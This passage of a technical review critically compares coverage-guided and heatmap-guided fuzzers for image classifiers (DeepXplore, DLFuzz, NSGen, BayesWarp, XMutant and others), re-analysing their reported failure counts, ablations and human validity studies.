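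The tester chooses the threshold t. Before applying it, the tester usually rescales the outputs within each layer, so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Here is a layer of four neurons, A to D, with a threshold of 0.5:

| Test image | Outputs of A, B, C, D | Rescaled outputs | Neurons above 0.5 | Coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 3, 5 | 0, 0.2, 0.6, 1 | C, D | 50% |
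| 2 | 4, 0, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 0.25, 0.5 | A | 75% |
| 3 | 0, 1, 4, 5 | 0, 0.2, 0.8, 1 | C, D | 75% |

The coverage formula does not depend on the classifier's answer. Image 2 raises coverage because it activates A, and it would do so even if the classifier answered correctly with full confidence. Image 3 adds no coverage, even if the classifier gets it wrong.

The result also depends heavily on the threshold, so a tester can make the same images look thorough or inadequate by changing it. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured the coverage of unaltered test images on eight networks. Average coverage was 86% with a threshold of 0, 23% with 0.2, 5% with 0.5 and 1% with 0.75.

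### From DeepXplore to SUNTest

DeepXplore introduced neuron coverage in 2017. It needs several classifiers trained for the same task, and it uses gradients to try to make one classifier disagree with the others while activating a neuron that no earlier test has activated. DLFuzz (2018) needs only one classifier. It adds noise that lowers the classifier's confidence in its original answer and raises the output of selected neurons.

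DeepHunter (2019) uses coverage later in the loop. It rotates, blurs or brightens an image without using neuron activations, then keeps the result for further mutation if coverage has risen. In DeepXplore and DLFuzz, coverage helps determine the mutation itself, so raising coverage and causing an error can require different changes to the same pixels.

Later fuzzers are more selective about neurons. As it runs, ADAPT (2020) adjusts its rule for choosing which neurons to activate. *Neuron Semantic-Guided Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks Fuzzing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents NSGen, which compares what the important neurons respond to instead of counting activated neurons. SUNTest (Guo and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on neurons it rates as suspicious.

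The survey covers 89 papers and lists 36 that count the errors their generated images reveal, but only eight that examine what the coverage guidance contributes. Guo and colleagues conclude that researchers still haven't explored this contribution enough.

### Does coverage track failures?

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the link directly by building test sets with different levels of coverage. They took two standard adversarial attacks and added a term that rewards even activation within a layer. For one of the attacks, the quantity to minimise became

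attack loss + size of the change + λ · Σₗ D(activations in layer l, uniform)

D measures how far the activations are from being equal, so a larger weight λ pushes more inactive neurons above the threshold. With λ between 0 and 100,000, Harel-Canada and colleagues produced 2,095 test sets of 100 images each. They used six image classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and two networks that steer a car.

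They then computed the correlation between coverage and the attack's success rate for all 64 combinations of network, attack and threshold. Only two correlations were strongly positive (0.76 and 0.75), and both came from the same attack on the same ten-layer MNIST classifier. A similar five-layer network had a correlation of −0.23 with the attack and threshold that gave 0.76 on the larger one. Of the 64 correlations, 33 were negative.

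Raising λ also made the attacks less successful. The average success rate was 65% with λ at 0, 53% at 1 and 35% at 100,000. This trend is weaker evidence against coverage than it looks, because almost any heavily weighted extra goal would divert an attack from causing errors. It does show a drawback for fuzzers such as DeepXplore and DLFuzz, which pursue both goals with the same pixel changes. It matters less for DeepHunter, where coverage only affects which images the fuzzer keeps. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the objective of test generation, but they don't call it useless.

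Other studies mostly had similar results. According to Guo and colleagues' summary, Li and colleagues (2019) found no significant correlation between coverage and the error rate on natural images. They attributed the success of high-coverage tests to the attack-like way testers had generated them. Yang and colleagues (2020) found more errors with gradient attacks than with coverage-driven generators.

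The evidence is more favourable for surprise coverage, a variant that measures how unusual a network's activations are compared with those on its training images. Yan and colleagues (2024) built test sets of equal size with different shares of adversarial images. Surprise coverage rose with the share of errors, but measures based on neuron outputs didn't. Wang and colleagues (2024) also found surprise coverage more informative about errors on natural images. Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that some coverage measures correlate with errors in metamorphic testing, though the correlation changes with the dataset, the type of mutation and the number of tests.

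Plain neuron coverage is therefore a poor guide to failures, though other measures of a network's internal activity may still be useful. Measures of the classifier's uncertainty are simpler, because they need only its output, and may work better. Guo and colleagues report that these measures correlated moderately to strongly with errors in work by Ma and colleagues (2021). BayesWarp uses a similar signal, since it follows the output confidences as well as a heatmap.

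### BayesWarp against ADAPT, SUNTest and NSGen

Duan and colleagues tested BayesWarp on six networks, two for each image dataset. Every fuzzer had the same 100 seeds per dataset, the same oracle and the same limit of 10,000 mutations per seed. The table gives the number of failures, rounded to the nearest ten. For BayesWarp, it gives the range across the Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad versions.

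| Network | Images | ADAPT | SUNTest | NSGen | BayesWarp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4 | MNIST | 1,820 | 1,290 | not run | 2,360–3,190 |
| LeNet-5 | MNIST | 1,540 | 1,650 | not run | 2,550–3,830 |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | not run | 2,090 | 4,120 | 4,220–4,750 |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | not run | 1,980 | 4,090 | 4,600–5,260 |
| VGG19 | ImageNet | 3,940 | not run | 4,630 | 5,210–6,150 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 2,840 | not run | 4,390 | 5,110–6,240 |

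BayesWarp found between 1.3 and 2.7 times as many failures as ADAPT and SUNTest. Its lead over NSGen was much smaller, from 2% with Grad-CAM on VGG16 to 42% with Integrated Gradients on ResNet50.

Duan and colleagues don't state whether these counts are totals for all 100 seeds or averages per seed. If they are totals, 5,000 failures would be 0.5% of all mutations; if they are averages, it would be half. They are probably averages. Each count is a mean over five runs, and the mean of five whole-number totals can only end in .0, .2, .4, .6 or .8, but several of the figures end in .5 or .7.

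The averages probably also leave out seeds without a failure. On LeNet-5 with Integrated Gradients, BayesWarp averaged 3,656 failures but broke only 33% of the seeds. If that average covered all 100 seeds, the broken seeds would need about 11,000 failures each on average, more than the 10,000 mutations allowed. If the averages do leave out unbroken seeds, the table understates BayesWarp's lead on MNIST, where it also broke more seeds than ADAPT.

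On MNIST, BayesWarp found failures for 33% to 49% of the seeds and ADAPT for 21% to 24%. With only 100 seeds, the sampling error on these rates is about 5 percentage points, so the weakest version of BayesWarp may not be better than ADAPT. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, BayesWarp found failures for every seed, compared with 59% to 65% for SUNTest and 81% to 83% for ADAPT. NSGen also found failures for every seed, so BayesWarp beats it only on the number of failures per seed and, in most cases, on time.

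Time per failure includes computing the heatmap and running the search. On CIFAR-10, BayesWarp took 0.31 to 0.41 seconds per failure, SUNTest 0.66 to 0.86, and NSGen 0.83 to 1.09. On ResNet50, the difference nearly disappears. NSGen took 1.87 seconds, while BayesWarp took 1.77 with Integrated Gradients, 1.95 with Grad-CAM, and 1.97 with SmoothGrad.

### More failures with lower coverage

BayesWarp's plain neuron coverage was lower than that of every competing fuzzer for which a comparison on the same network is available. On LeNet-4, for example, it was 60% to 62%, compared with 75% for ADAPT. Duan and colleagues also measured coverage in two other ways, and the order reversed. These are the figures for ResNet50:

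| Measure | ADAPT | NSGen | BayesWarp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 2,840 | 4,390 | 5,110–6,240 |
| Plain neuron coverage | 38% | 41% | 30–32% |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 8% | 10% | 20–23% |
| Critical neuron coverage | 7% | 9% | 23–24% |

BayesWarp's plain coverage is probably lower because it changes only part of the image, while a change to the whole image can affect neurons that respond to any part of it. The fuzzer doesn't need those extra neurons to cause an error. The results for the three versions of BayesWarp also fit this explanation. The Grad-CAM version had the highest plain coverage and the fewest failures on all six networks, although the differences in coverage were small. But higher coverage doesn't always mean fewer failures, since NSGen had both higher coverage and more failures than ADAPT on the two ImageNet networks.

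Top-k coverage counts the neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer on at least one test. Duan and colleagues set k to 3 for MNIST, 5 for CIFAR-10 and 30 for ImageNet. Adding tests can never lower top-k or plain coverage. BayesWarp saves more failures as tests, which could partly explain its higher top-k coverage and makes its lower plain coverage more striking.

Critical neuron coverage counts only neurons that matter to the classifier's decision. It follows a 2024 fuzzer called CriticalFuzz and scores a neuron n by

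importance(n) = |∂s/∂aₙ · aₙ|

where aₙ is the neuron's activation and s is the classifier's confidence in its answer. The top 10% of neurons in each layer count as critical. A test covers one of them if the neuron's activation changes enough and its gradient is also among the largest.

This score is similar to BayesWarp's heatmaps because both are computed from gradients. A fuzzer that changes areas with large gradients is likely to affect neurons with large gradients, whether or not those neurons are better targets for testing. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that the score may favour BayesWarp and treat it only as supporting evidence. The failure counts don't have this problem, so they are the better basis for comparison.

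### XMutant against the pixel-level tools

Chen and colleagues compared XMutant with DLFuzz, DeepXplore and FGSM on the same 2,000 MNIST seeds. FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, is the one-step form of the standard gradient attack and doesn't use coverage. XMutant used Grad-CAM++ heatmaps and moved control points towards their attractors.

| Tool | What it changes | Guidance | Seeds with a failure | Seconds per failure |
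|---|---|---|---|---|
| XMutant | Control points of the curves | Heatmap | 74% | 0.33 |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | Gradient and coverage | 60% | 0.65 |
| FGSM | Pixels | Gradient | 44% | 0.37 |
| DeepXplore | A patch of pixels in one corner | Gradient and coverage | 2.2% | 76.84 |

The published table gives DeepXplore's rate as 0.02%, but Chen and colleagues report that DeepXplore produced 44 failures from the 2,000 seeds, which is 2.2%. The table probably shows the fraction 0.022 rounded to 0.02, with a percent sign added.

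Even the corrected rate is a poor measure of coverage guidance. DeepXplore added noise only in a window at the upper left of the image, which is usually blank background in MNIST. A fuzzer that can barely alter the digit will find few failures, however it chooses its changes. Chen and colleagues ran DeepXplore and DLFuzz with default settings, and DeepXplore's defaults clearly don't suit this task.

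The gap between XMutant and the other two tools depends on when XMutant stops. Chen and colleagues don't give a budget for this comparison, but XMutant's 74% matches the rate it reached with Grad-CAM++ after 200 mutations in the main digit experiment. After 100 mutations it had reached only 36%, which would put it behind both DLFuzz and FGSM. Mutation counts also aren't comparable between tools, since one FGSM step changes the whole image and one XMutant step moves a single point. Time per failure is easier to compare, and by that measure XMutant is only slightly faster than FGSM.

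The limits on total change also differ. Chen and colleagues raised the strength of FGSM in steps but stopped at 20%, because stronger noise made the digits unrecognisable. XMutant's small changes can accumulate without a similar limit. With a higher limit, FGSM would have made the classifier fail on images from more seeds, but many of those images would have been useless as tests.

The 16-point difference between DLFuzz (60%) and FGSM (44%) can't be attributed to coverage alone, because the two methods also differ in their objectives and in how they add noise. Likewise, XMutant's lead can't be attributed entirely to the heatmap.

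### Changing only the guidance

A controlled comparison would use the same mutations for both fuzzers, with a heatmap guiding one and coverage guiding the other. Neither main study includes such a comparison. The main digit experiment by Chen and colleagues compared the heatmap only with random choice. Duan and colleagues compared BayesWarp's smooth brightness changes with the other fuzzers' own mutations.

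The choice of competitors also limits what can be concluded from the BayesWarp results. ADAPT ran only on MNIST and ImageNet, SUNTest only on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and NSGen only on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Duan and colleagues explain that some of these tools have rules tied to particular networks and that adapting the rules could change how the tools behave, so they describe some of the results as reference comparisons. The precaution is sensible, but it means that BayesWarp's lead over any one competitor can't be compared across all three datasets.

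Huang and colleagues came closest to a clean comparison when they tested NSGen against 12 coverage measures on three networks and four image collections. They used the same seeds, mutations and budget throughout and changed only the rule for keeping mutated images. The 95 mutations included blurring, rotation and changes of artistic style. Each run started from 1,000 seeds and ended after 10,000 rounds or six hours.

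NSGen's rule relies on an explanation method, applied to neurons instead of pixels:

1. Before fuzzing, write a short description of what each neuron responds to, such as a beak or grass.
2. For the seed and the mutated image, use Integrated Gradients to find the neuron that contributes most to the answer in each of several layers.
3. Combine the descriptions of those neurons with the predicted class names into one sentence per image.
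4. Convert both sentences into lists of numbers with a language model and compute their similarity.
5. Keep the mutated image if the similarity is below a threshold.

The results for ResNet50 show how much the rules differ. K-multisection coverage divides each neuron's normal range of outputs into 100 sections and counts how many the tests reach. NLC, which Huang and colleagues treat as the best existing measure, uses the joint activity of all neurons in a layer.

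| Rule for keeping images | CIFAR-10: kept | CIFAR-10: failures among them | ImageNet: kept | ImageNet: failures among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain neuron coverage | 1,897 | 1,252 (66%) | 4,041 | 3,160 (78%) |
| K-multisection coverage | 9,889 | 5,157 (52%) | 10,000 | 6,877 (69%) |
| NLC | 10,000 | 5,010 (50%) | 9,980 | 6,651 (67%) |
| NSGen | 10,000 | 8,075 (81%) | 9,935 | 9,815 (99%) |

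Across all networks and collections, NSGen found 21% to 61% more failures than NLC. The raw counts exaggerate the weakness of plain coverage, however, because they include only the images that a rule keeps. Once the mutations have activated most of the neurons they can reach, few new images raise plain coverage, and the fuzzer discards the rest, including any failures. For one of the 12 measures, the first image gave full coverage, so the fuzzer kept no others.

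The percentages are more informative. In 11 of the 12 combinations of network and collection, a larger share of the kept images were failures under plain coverage than under NLC. NLC kept almost every image it could, so its percentage is close to what a fuzzer would get with little selection. A rise in plain coverage therefore seems to carry some information about failures here, probably because a drastic change, such as a new artistic style, tends both to activate new neurons and to make the classifier fail.

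NSGen's higher percentage doesn't come entirely from its explanations. The sentences include the predicted class names, so a change in the classifier's answer lowers their similarity even if the important neurons stay the same. The rule therefore partly selects failures by checking whether the answer changed. Running NSGen without the class names would show how much the neurons contribute on their own.

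This experiment also doesn't settle where to change an image, because NSGen uses the explanation only to judge a mutation it has already made. NSGen is BayesWarp's strongest competitor, and because it relies on Integrated Gradients, BayesWarp's lead over it is a lead over another explanation-based fuzzer. Only the results for ADAPT and SUNTest compare a heatmap with more conventional neuron-based guidance.

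### Building the explanation into the coverage measure

DeepImportance (2020) offers another way to combine explanations and coverage. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the classifier's output and divides the score among the neurons of each earlier layer, keeping the total the same. This identifies the neurons in a chosen layer that contribute most to the network's decisions on its training images. DeepImportance then sorts each important neuron's activations into a few groups, such as low, medium and high, and measures

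coverage = (combinations of groups that the tests reach) / (all possible combinations)

Suppose there are two important neurons, one with three groups of activation values and the other with two. That makes six combinations, so tests that reach four of them have 67% coverage. A single image that activates both neurons could already bring plain neuron coverage to 100%. DeepImportance would require more images, for example ones that activate one neuron strongly and the other weakly, so it is harder to reach full coverage with a few similar tests.

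The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of neurons. Ten important neurons with three groups each have 59,049 combinations, so 10,000 tests could cover at most 17% of them. Some combinations may also be impossible for any realistic image, and a tester can't easily tell these from combinations the tests have missed.

Guo and colleagues describe an evaluation that used small pixel changes to the seeds to create more varied test sets, then checked whether coverage responded. Such a response wouldn't show that the measure helps a fuzzer find more failures. The survey nevertheless recommends explanation methods for tying coverage more closely to the purpose of a test. A fuzzer could combine the two by using a heatmap to choose where to mutate and DeepImportance to decide which of the resulting images to keep.

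## Why does the guidance help, and which part of it does the work?

A heatmap can help a fuzzer choose where to change an image and in which direction to change it. In XMutant's experiments on digit images, most of the gain came from choosing the direction. BayesWarp uses the heatmap only to choose where to make changes, and searches for the direction separately. Neither study tested whether a simpler guide, such as an edge map, would have worked as well.

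### A calculation with a linear score

Suppose the correct class's lead over the next class is a weighted sum of a digit's 784 pixels. Forty pixels have a weight of +1 or −1, and the others have a weight of 0. Each mutation makes one pixel brighter or darker by one unit, and the classifier misclassifies the digit once the lead falls below zero.

A fuzzer that picks the pixel and the direction at random changes one of the 40 pixels 5.1% of the time. Half of those changes are in the right direction, so 2.6% of its mutations reduce the lead and another 2.6% increase it. Restricting the fuzzer to the 40 pixels raises the share of mutations that reduce the lead to 50%, and also choosing the right direction raises it to 100%.

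The difference grows over many mutations, because changes in the right direction add up while random ones mostly cancel out. After n random one-unit steps, the lead has typically moved by only √n units and is as likely to have grown as shrunk.

| What guides the fuzzer | Mutations that help | Mutations that hurt | Typical change in the lead after 100 mutations | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
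| Nothing | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2 units, up or down | 7 units, up or down |
| Place | 50% | 50% | 10 units, up or down | 32 units, up or down |
| Direction | 5.1% | 0% | 5 units down | 51 units down |
| Place and direction | 100% | 0% | 100 units down | 1,000 units down |

Knowing where to mutate multiplies the random fuzzer's typical movement by 4.4 however long the run, while the benefit of knowing which direction to mutate in keeps growing as the run gets longer. Place alone therefore moves the lead further in short runs, but direction alone overtakes it after about 380 mutations. This happens much sooner when there are fewer parts to choose from, and would take only about 7 mutations if 5 of a digit's 13 control points mattered.

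These figures assume that the fuzzer keeps every mutation, as XMutant does. If it instead undid the mutations that raised the lead, 100 mutations would lower the lead by about 2.6 units with no guidance, 50 with guidance on place, and 100 with guidance on both place and direction. Knowing the place would then multiply the reduction by about 20. Also knowing the direction would only double it, because the classifier's output already shows which changes went the wrong way.

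Attacks that use only the classifier's output rely on this kind of feedback. *Square Attack* (2019) uses random search, and it succeeded more often and with fewer classifier runs than the best such attacks at the time. *STROKE* (2026) cites a similar random-search method as evidence that carefully designed rules for proposing and accepting changes can be highly effective.

The linear score is a simplification. In a real network, most pixels have some influence, and a pixel's influence changes as the rest of the image changes, so a direction that lowers the lead at first may later stop lowering it. Pixels also have a limited range, so a fuzzer can't keep darkening the same one indefinitely. A single mutation also usually changes many pixels at once.

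Even so, real networks behave somewhat like the linear model. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) calculated that for a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs, random noise has to be at least 15 times as large as a well-aimed change to cause errors. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the analysis to networks whose decision boundary (the surface in image space where the answer changes) is nearly flat. For an image with d pixel values, a change in a random direction has to be about √d times as large as the smallest effective change to cause an error, or about 28 times as large on MNIST.

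Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can use only m randomly chosen dimensions but finds the best direction within them. This attacker needs a change about √(d/m) times as large as the smallest one that works with all d dimensions. With a random quarter of the dimensions, for example, the change must be about twice as large. They tested the formula on four networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and the average result was within 10% of it, even when m was only 1% of d. The best direction within a randomly chosen part of the image is therefore far better than a random direction in the whole image.

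### On digits, the direction does most of the work

The versions of XMutant that Chen and colleagues ran with and without the attractor show how much each part contributes. These are the shares of seeds with a failure after 100 mutations:

| How the fuzzer chooses the point and the angle | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM++ | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at random, without a heatmap | 6% | 6% | 6% |
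| Point by heat in its window, random angle | 11% | 9% | 13% |
| Point by heat in its cluster, random angle | 11% | 7% | 13% |
| Point by heat in its cluster, towards the attractor | 44% | 36% | 34% |

Choosing the point by heat raised the rate from 6% to between 7% and 13%. With Grad-CAM++ and clusters, the gain was one percentage point, about the size of the sampling error. Adding the attractor raised the rate to between 34% and 44%.

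The number of mutations needed shows the same pattern. The baseline reached 43% after 500 mutations. XMutant with SmoothGrad reached the same percentage after about 360 when it used the clusters only to choose the point, and after slightly under 100 when it also used the attractor to choose the direction. Choosing the point by heat therefore cut the number of mutations by a factor of about 1.4, and choosing the direction cut it by a further factor of 3.6.

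When a digit is described by curves, choosing the point to mutate more carefully helps little. All the control points belong to the digit's outline, so even a random fuzzer never mutates an empty corner. XMutant is also only slightly more likely to choose hot points than others. Random directions are less of a disadvantage here too. By the square-root rule, a random direction needs about 5 times the smallest change with 26 coordinates, compared with 28 times with 784 pixels.

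Integrated Gradients did best when the angle was random and worst when XMutant moved points towards the attractor, so it apparently picked slightly better points but gave worse directions. The directions may be worse because its attractors mostly thin the strokes, while SmoothGrad's can also extend a stroke into a gap. Chen and colleagues offer a more general explanation, that SmoothGrad reflects the gradients at the input more directly.

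They didn't test the remaining combination, a randomly chosen point that moves towards its attractor. If it also reached about 40% after 100 mutations, XMutant could drop its weighting of control points.

The driving experiment showed the opposite: using heat to choose the side added little. Versions that used heat only to choose the point found failures on 64% to 75% of the roads within 10 mutations, compared with 51% for the baseline. The size of the steps may explain why the experiments differed. In the driving experiment, the steps are so large that most roads fail within 10 to 20 mutations spread over 12 points. Few points move more than once or twice, so moves in a consistent direction have little chance to accumulate.

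### BayesWarp without its region or its search

Duan and colleagues removed one part of BayesWarp at a time, using the SmoothGrad version. They first let it change the whole image instead of the heatmap's region. They then restored the region but replaced Bayesian optimisation with random settings of the brightness grid. The table gives the number of failures:

| Network | Full version | Whole image | Loss | Random search in the region | Share of the full version |
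|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4 | 3,190.4 | 1,925.1 | 40% | 159.5 | 5.0% |
| LeNet-5 | 3,828.9 | 2,088.4 | 45% | 191.4 | 5.0% |
| VGG16 | 4,752.0 | 2,580.6 | 46% | 237.6 | 5.0% |
| ResNet18 | 5,264.6 | 3,106.1 | 41% | 263.2 | 5.0% |
| VGG19 | 5,754.1 | 2,685.3 | 53% | 287.7 | 5.0% |
| ResNet50 | 5,604.2 | 2,914.2 | 48% | 280.2 | 5.0% |

At face value, the search matters much more than the region. This would fit the linear calculation, since a region without a search determines where to change the image but not in which direction to change it.

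However, the results for random search are suspiciously uniform. In all six rows, its failure count is 5% of the full version's, to the last printed digit. The networks range from a small digit classifier to ResNet50, and each count is an average over five runs with different random seeds. Even if the true share were 5% for every network, chance would shift the counts by more than a tenth of a failure. The counts look more like they were calculated by multiplication than measured separately, and Duan and colleagues don't comment on the pattern.

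On MNIST, replacing Bayesian optimisation with random search cut the share of seeds with a failure on LeNet-4 from 47% to 3%. This is also surprising because there is only one brightness value to choose, so random search should do nearly as well. Many of the full version's failures may come from something other than the brightness value, such as the noise that BayesWarp adds when its search stalls. The ablation is therefore weak evidence of how much the Bayesian search contributes.

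The whole-image results vary as one would expect of real measurements. BayesWarp found 40% to 53% fewer failures when it could change the whole image instead of only the region marked by the heatmap. On the four larger networks, the share of seeds with a failure fell from 100% to between 46% and 59%, so about half of the seeds failed only when BayesWarp confined its changes to the region.

Duan and colleagues attribute this to the region's importance for the classifier's decision. They also argue that the region makes the search simpler, but BayesWarp searches the same number of values either way, because it lays the same grid over the region or the whole image. On ImageNet, a 4 by 4 grid over the whole image has cells of 56 by 56 pixels. Over a square region with a quarter of the image's area, the cells are 28 by 28, so the search can make finer changes. A brightness change that stops at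 the edge of a box can also create a visible border, which might confuse the classifier. Both effects would occur wherever the box was placed.

Confining the changes can make an attack less successful. *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (2025) tested a one-step gradient attack on 50 photographs. The attack succeeded on 76% when it could change the whole image and on 72% when it could change only the central three quarters, a difference of two photographs. In *Latent Danger Zone* (2025), an attack on CIFAR-10 became less successful and needed more classifier runs as the area it could change shrank. Attacks that already have a good direction for every pixel lose useful changes when they have to leave some pixels alone.

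*Attention-Guided Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Large-Scale Multiobjective Evolutionary Optimization* (2021) compared two evolutionary searches, which work by trial and error. One covered the whole image, and the other was limited by an attention map, a heatmap of the areas that matter. The limited search converged more easily. But this comparison has the same weakness as BayesWarp's, because it changes both the size of the search area and how the attack chooses it.

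### The missing controls

The most useful control for BayesWarp would be to move the heatmap's boxes to random positions without changing their size. If BayesWarp then found as many failures, its advantage would come from finer changes or from the borders of the boxes, and the heatmap would be unnecessary.

The result could well be close when the region is large. By the formula of Fawzi and colleagues, the smallest change that flips the label within a random 60% of the dimensions, the most that BayesWarp allows, is only 1.3 times the smallest possible one, so even a perfect heatmap could hardly improve on a random choice. With 10% of the dimensions, the factor is 3.2, and a good choice could help more. The formula is only a rough guide here, because boxes of neighbouring pixels aren't random dimensions. On MNIST, many random boxes would cover mostly blank background. A box in the centre would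 be a tougher test, because it would usually contain the digit and needs no heatmap.

The closest existing comparison involves systems that describe pictures in words. In *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Kwak, Cao and colleagues, 2026), an attack that followed an attention map fooled one such system on 52% of images, compared with 36% for an earlier attack that sampled regions at random.

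A shuffled heatmap, with the original's values in random positions, would test whether the heat has to be in the right places. If XMutant did as well with it, the gain would have to come from something other than the classifier's sensitivity, such as repeatedly moving points in similar directions. Shuffling single pixels wouldn't work for BayesWarp, because the hottest 10% would scatter into patches too small to keep. A tester could use another image's heatmap instead. If that image were from the same class, the test would also show whether the heatmap has to fit the particular seed.

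Research on visual question answering, in which a network answers questions about a picture, shows why such a control matters. Two training methods designed to make networks rely on the regions that people considered important had improved accuracy. *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) inverted the importance scores so that the methods favoured irrelevant regions, and accuracy stayed within 0.3% of the original.

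Replacing the heatmap with an edge map would show whether the fuzzer needs information from the classifier. An edge map marks where brightness changes abruptly, and a simple filter can compute it from the image alone. Heatmaps may partly follow edges too, which is one reason researchers also test them on untrained networks. If an edge map worked as well as the heatmap, the guidance would amount to "change the outlines", and a tester wouldn't need access to the network's gradients. *Guessing Smart* (2018) made an attack considerably more efficient without a heatmap, by concentrating its changes where the current image differed most from the original.

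For XMutant's directions, the obvious control is to move each control point towards the centre of the ink in its cluster:

aₖ = Σᵢ xᵢ · pᵢ / Σᵢ xᵢ

This is the attractor formula with each pixel's brightness xᵢ in place of its heat. If this control did as well, XMutant's success would come from systematically thinning or shrinking parts of the digit, which could cause failures wherever the classifier is sensitive. This is plausible because Chen and colleagues describe the move in their illustration as contracting the hot area. The control would also be much faster, because it needs no heatmap.

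Moving points directly away from the attractor would test whether the guidance helps because it picks the right direction or only because it keeps moving a point the same way. If moving away caused failures as quickly as moving towards the attractor, keeping to one direction would be enough. Chen and colleagues ran the equivalent test on roads, where moving towards the colder side sometimes worked better, but they did not run it on digits.

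These controls matter even more because Chen and colleagues treat the heatmap as only a rough guide, and another one that takes almost no time to compute might be good enough.

### Heat fades and spreads as confidence falls

To understand why the guidance works, Chen and colleagues followed a single seed through three versions of the fuzzing process, using SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM++. They measured the average heat before rescaling and the heatmap's entropy, which is low when the heat is concentrated and high when it is spread out. If qᵢ is pixel i's share of the total heat, the entropy is

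−Σᵢ qᵢ · log₂ qᵢ

Heat shared equally by 10 pixels has an entropy of 3.3 bits, and heat shared equally by all 784 has 9.6 bits.

As the classifier's confidence fell, the average heat fell too, especially in runs guided by XMutant. With Grad-CAM++, it fell so far that Chen and colleagues plotted it on a logarithmic scale. The entropy rose in XMutant's runs, more clearly with SmoothGrad than with Grad-CAM++. Chen and colleagues interpret this as the network gradually losing its focus.

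The fading can't explain why XMutant finds failures faster. XMutant rescales every heatmap to between 0 and 1 before using it, so a faint map and a strong one with the same pattern lead to the same mutations. For Grad-CAM++, the fading may result largely from the formula, which multiplies the heat by exp(S), where S is the logit. If the logit drops from 10 to 5, this factor alone makes the heat about 148 times weaker. Chen and colleagues instead attribute the steep fall to weakening gradients in the last convolutional layer.

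The spreading affects XMutant's choices, but it probably makes the guidance weaker. As the heat evens out, the weights of the control points depend less on what the classifier responds to, and each attractor moves towards the middle of its cluster. Both changes therefore seem to accompany the fall in confidence rather than cause the faster failures. With only one seed, it isn't clear how common they are. A better test would compare many digits at the same confidence and check whether those with more widely spread heat fail after fewer further mutations.

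## Are the failures real, and do they differ from one another?

The failure rates so far depend on the assumption that a changed image keeps its seed's label. If XMutant has changed a 3 into a convincing 8, the answer "8" counts as a failure although the classifier is right. The oracle also misses a real mistake if the classifier still answers "3" for that image.

Following a heatmap could make false failures more common. An accurate classifier probably relies on much the same parts of a digit as a person, so changing the hot areas may also change what a person sees. In earlier work on DeepJanus, Riccio and Tonella found that people were more likely to judge a failing image invalid if the tool had generated it for an accurate network than for a weak one. But a guided fuzzer needs fewer mutations to cause a failure, so it has fewer chances to distort the digit.

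### What people saw in XMutant's digits

Chen and colleagues drew 200 failures at random from the best versions of XMutant and the random baseline. They asked ten people to name each digit or mark it as unrecognisable. After about 300 mutations, the results for XMutant settled at around 90% valid (the answer named a digit) and 70% label-preserving (the answer named the seed's digit).

XMutant's raw failure rate on digits was 99%. If the sample is representative, XMutant found real failures for about 69% of the seeds. The sampling error is 3 to 5 percentage points, depending on whether the sample had 200 digits per fuzzer or 200 in total. A tester could raise the 69% by restarting XMutant on the seeds whose labels had changed, since its random choices would mutate the digit differently.

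The baseline did worse on both measures, and its rates kept falling as the number of mutations grew. Its raw failure rate was 70% and it preserved fewer than 70% of labels, so it found real failures for fewer than 49% of the seeds. XMutant therefore still leads when only real failures are counted.

The two trends are not quite comparable, however, because XMutant with SmoothGrad found nearly all its failures within 400 mutations, while the baseline found half of its failures after that point. If the validity rates are cumulative, as the failure rates are, XMutant's could fall only slightly after 400 mutations. Meanwhile, the baseline kept adding digits that had been through hundreds of random moves.

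For film reviews, Chen and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge the failures. It rated more than 89% of them valid, which is the paper's headline figure, and judged that a smaller share, more than 75%, kept their original sentiment label.

### An automatic validator can miss a changed label

Chen and colleagues also ran the digits through SelfOracle, a validator built on a network that compresses and reconstructs images. The network learns from ordinary MNIST digits, so it reconstructs unusual images poorly, and SelfOracle rejects an image if the reconstruction error is too large. It accepted about 95% of XMutant's failures, but its acceptance rate for the baseline's failures fell steeply after about 200 mutations.

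The paper gives SelfOracle's false-alarm rate as 0.05% but also describes 95% as the validity threshold, so the intended rate is probably 5%. In that case SelfOracle would also reject 5% of genuine digits, so XMutant's failures pass as often as real digits do. But a 3 that has turned into a well-formed 8 would also pass.

Riccio and Tonella measured this gap with 220 human assessors and five test generators. Two people judged each image, and the study excluded images on which they disagreed. The table gives the percentage of failures that people judged valid and the percentage of those that kept the seed's label. SVHN is the collection of photographed house numbers.

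| Generator | What it changes | MNIST: valid | MNIST: label kept | SVHN: valid | SVHN: label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% |
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% |
| DeepJanus | Control points | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% |
| SINVAD | Latent code | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | Values inside a generative model | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% |

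SelfOracle accepted every MNIST image from SINVAD, although 42% of the valid ones no longer matched their original label. It also misjudged the validity of DeepXplore's digits, accepting all 18 that people judged invalid and rejecting 60 of the 75 that people could read, probably because it was trained only on digits on a clean black background.

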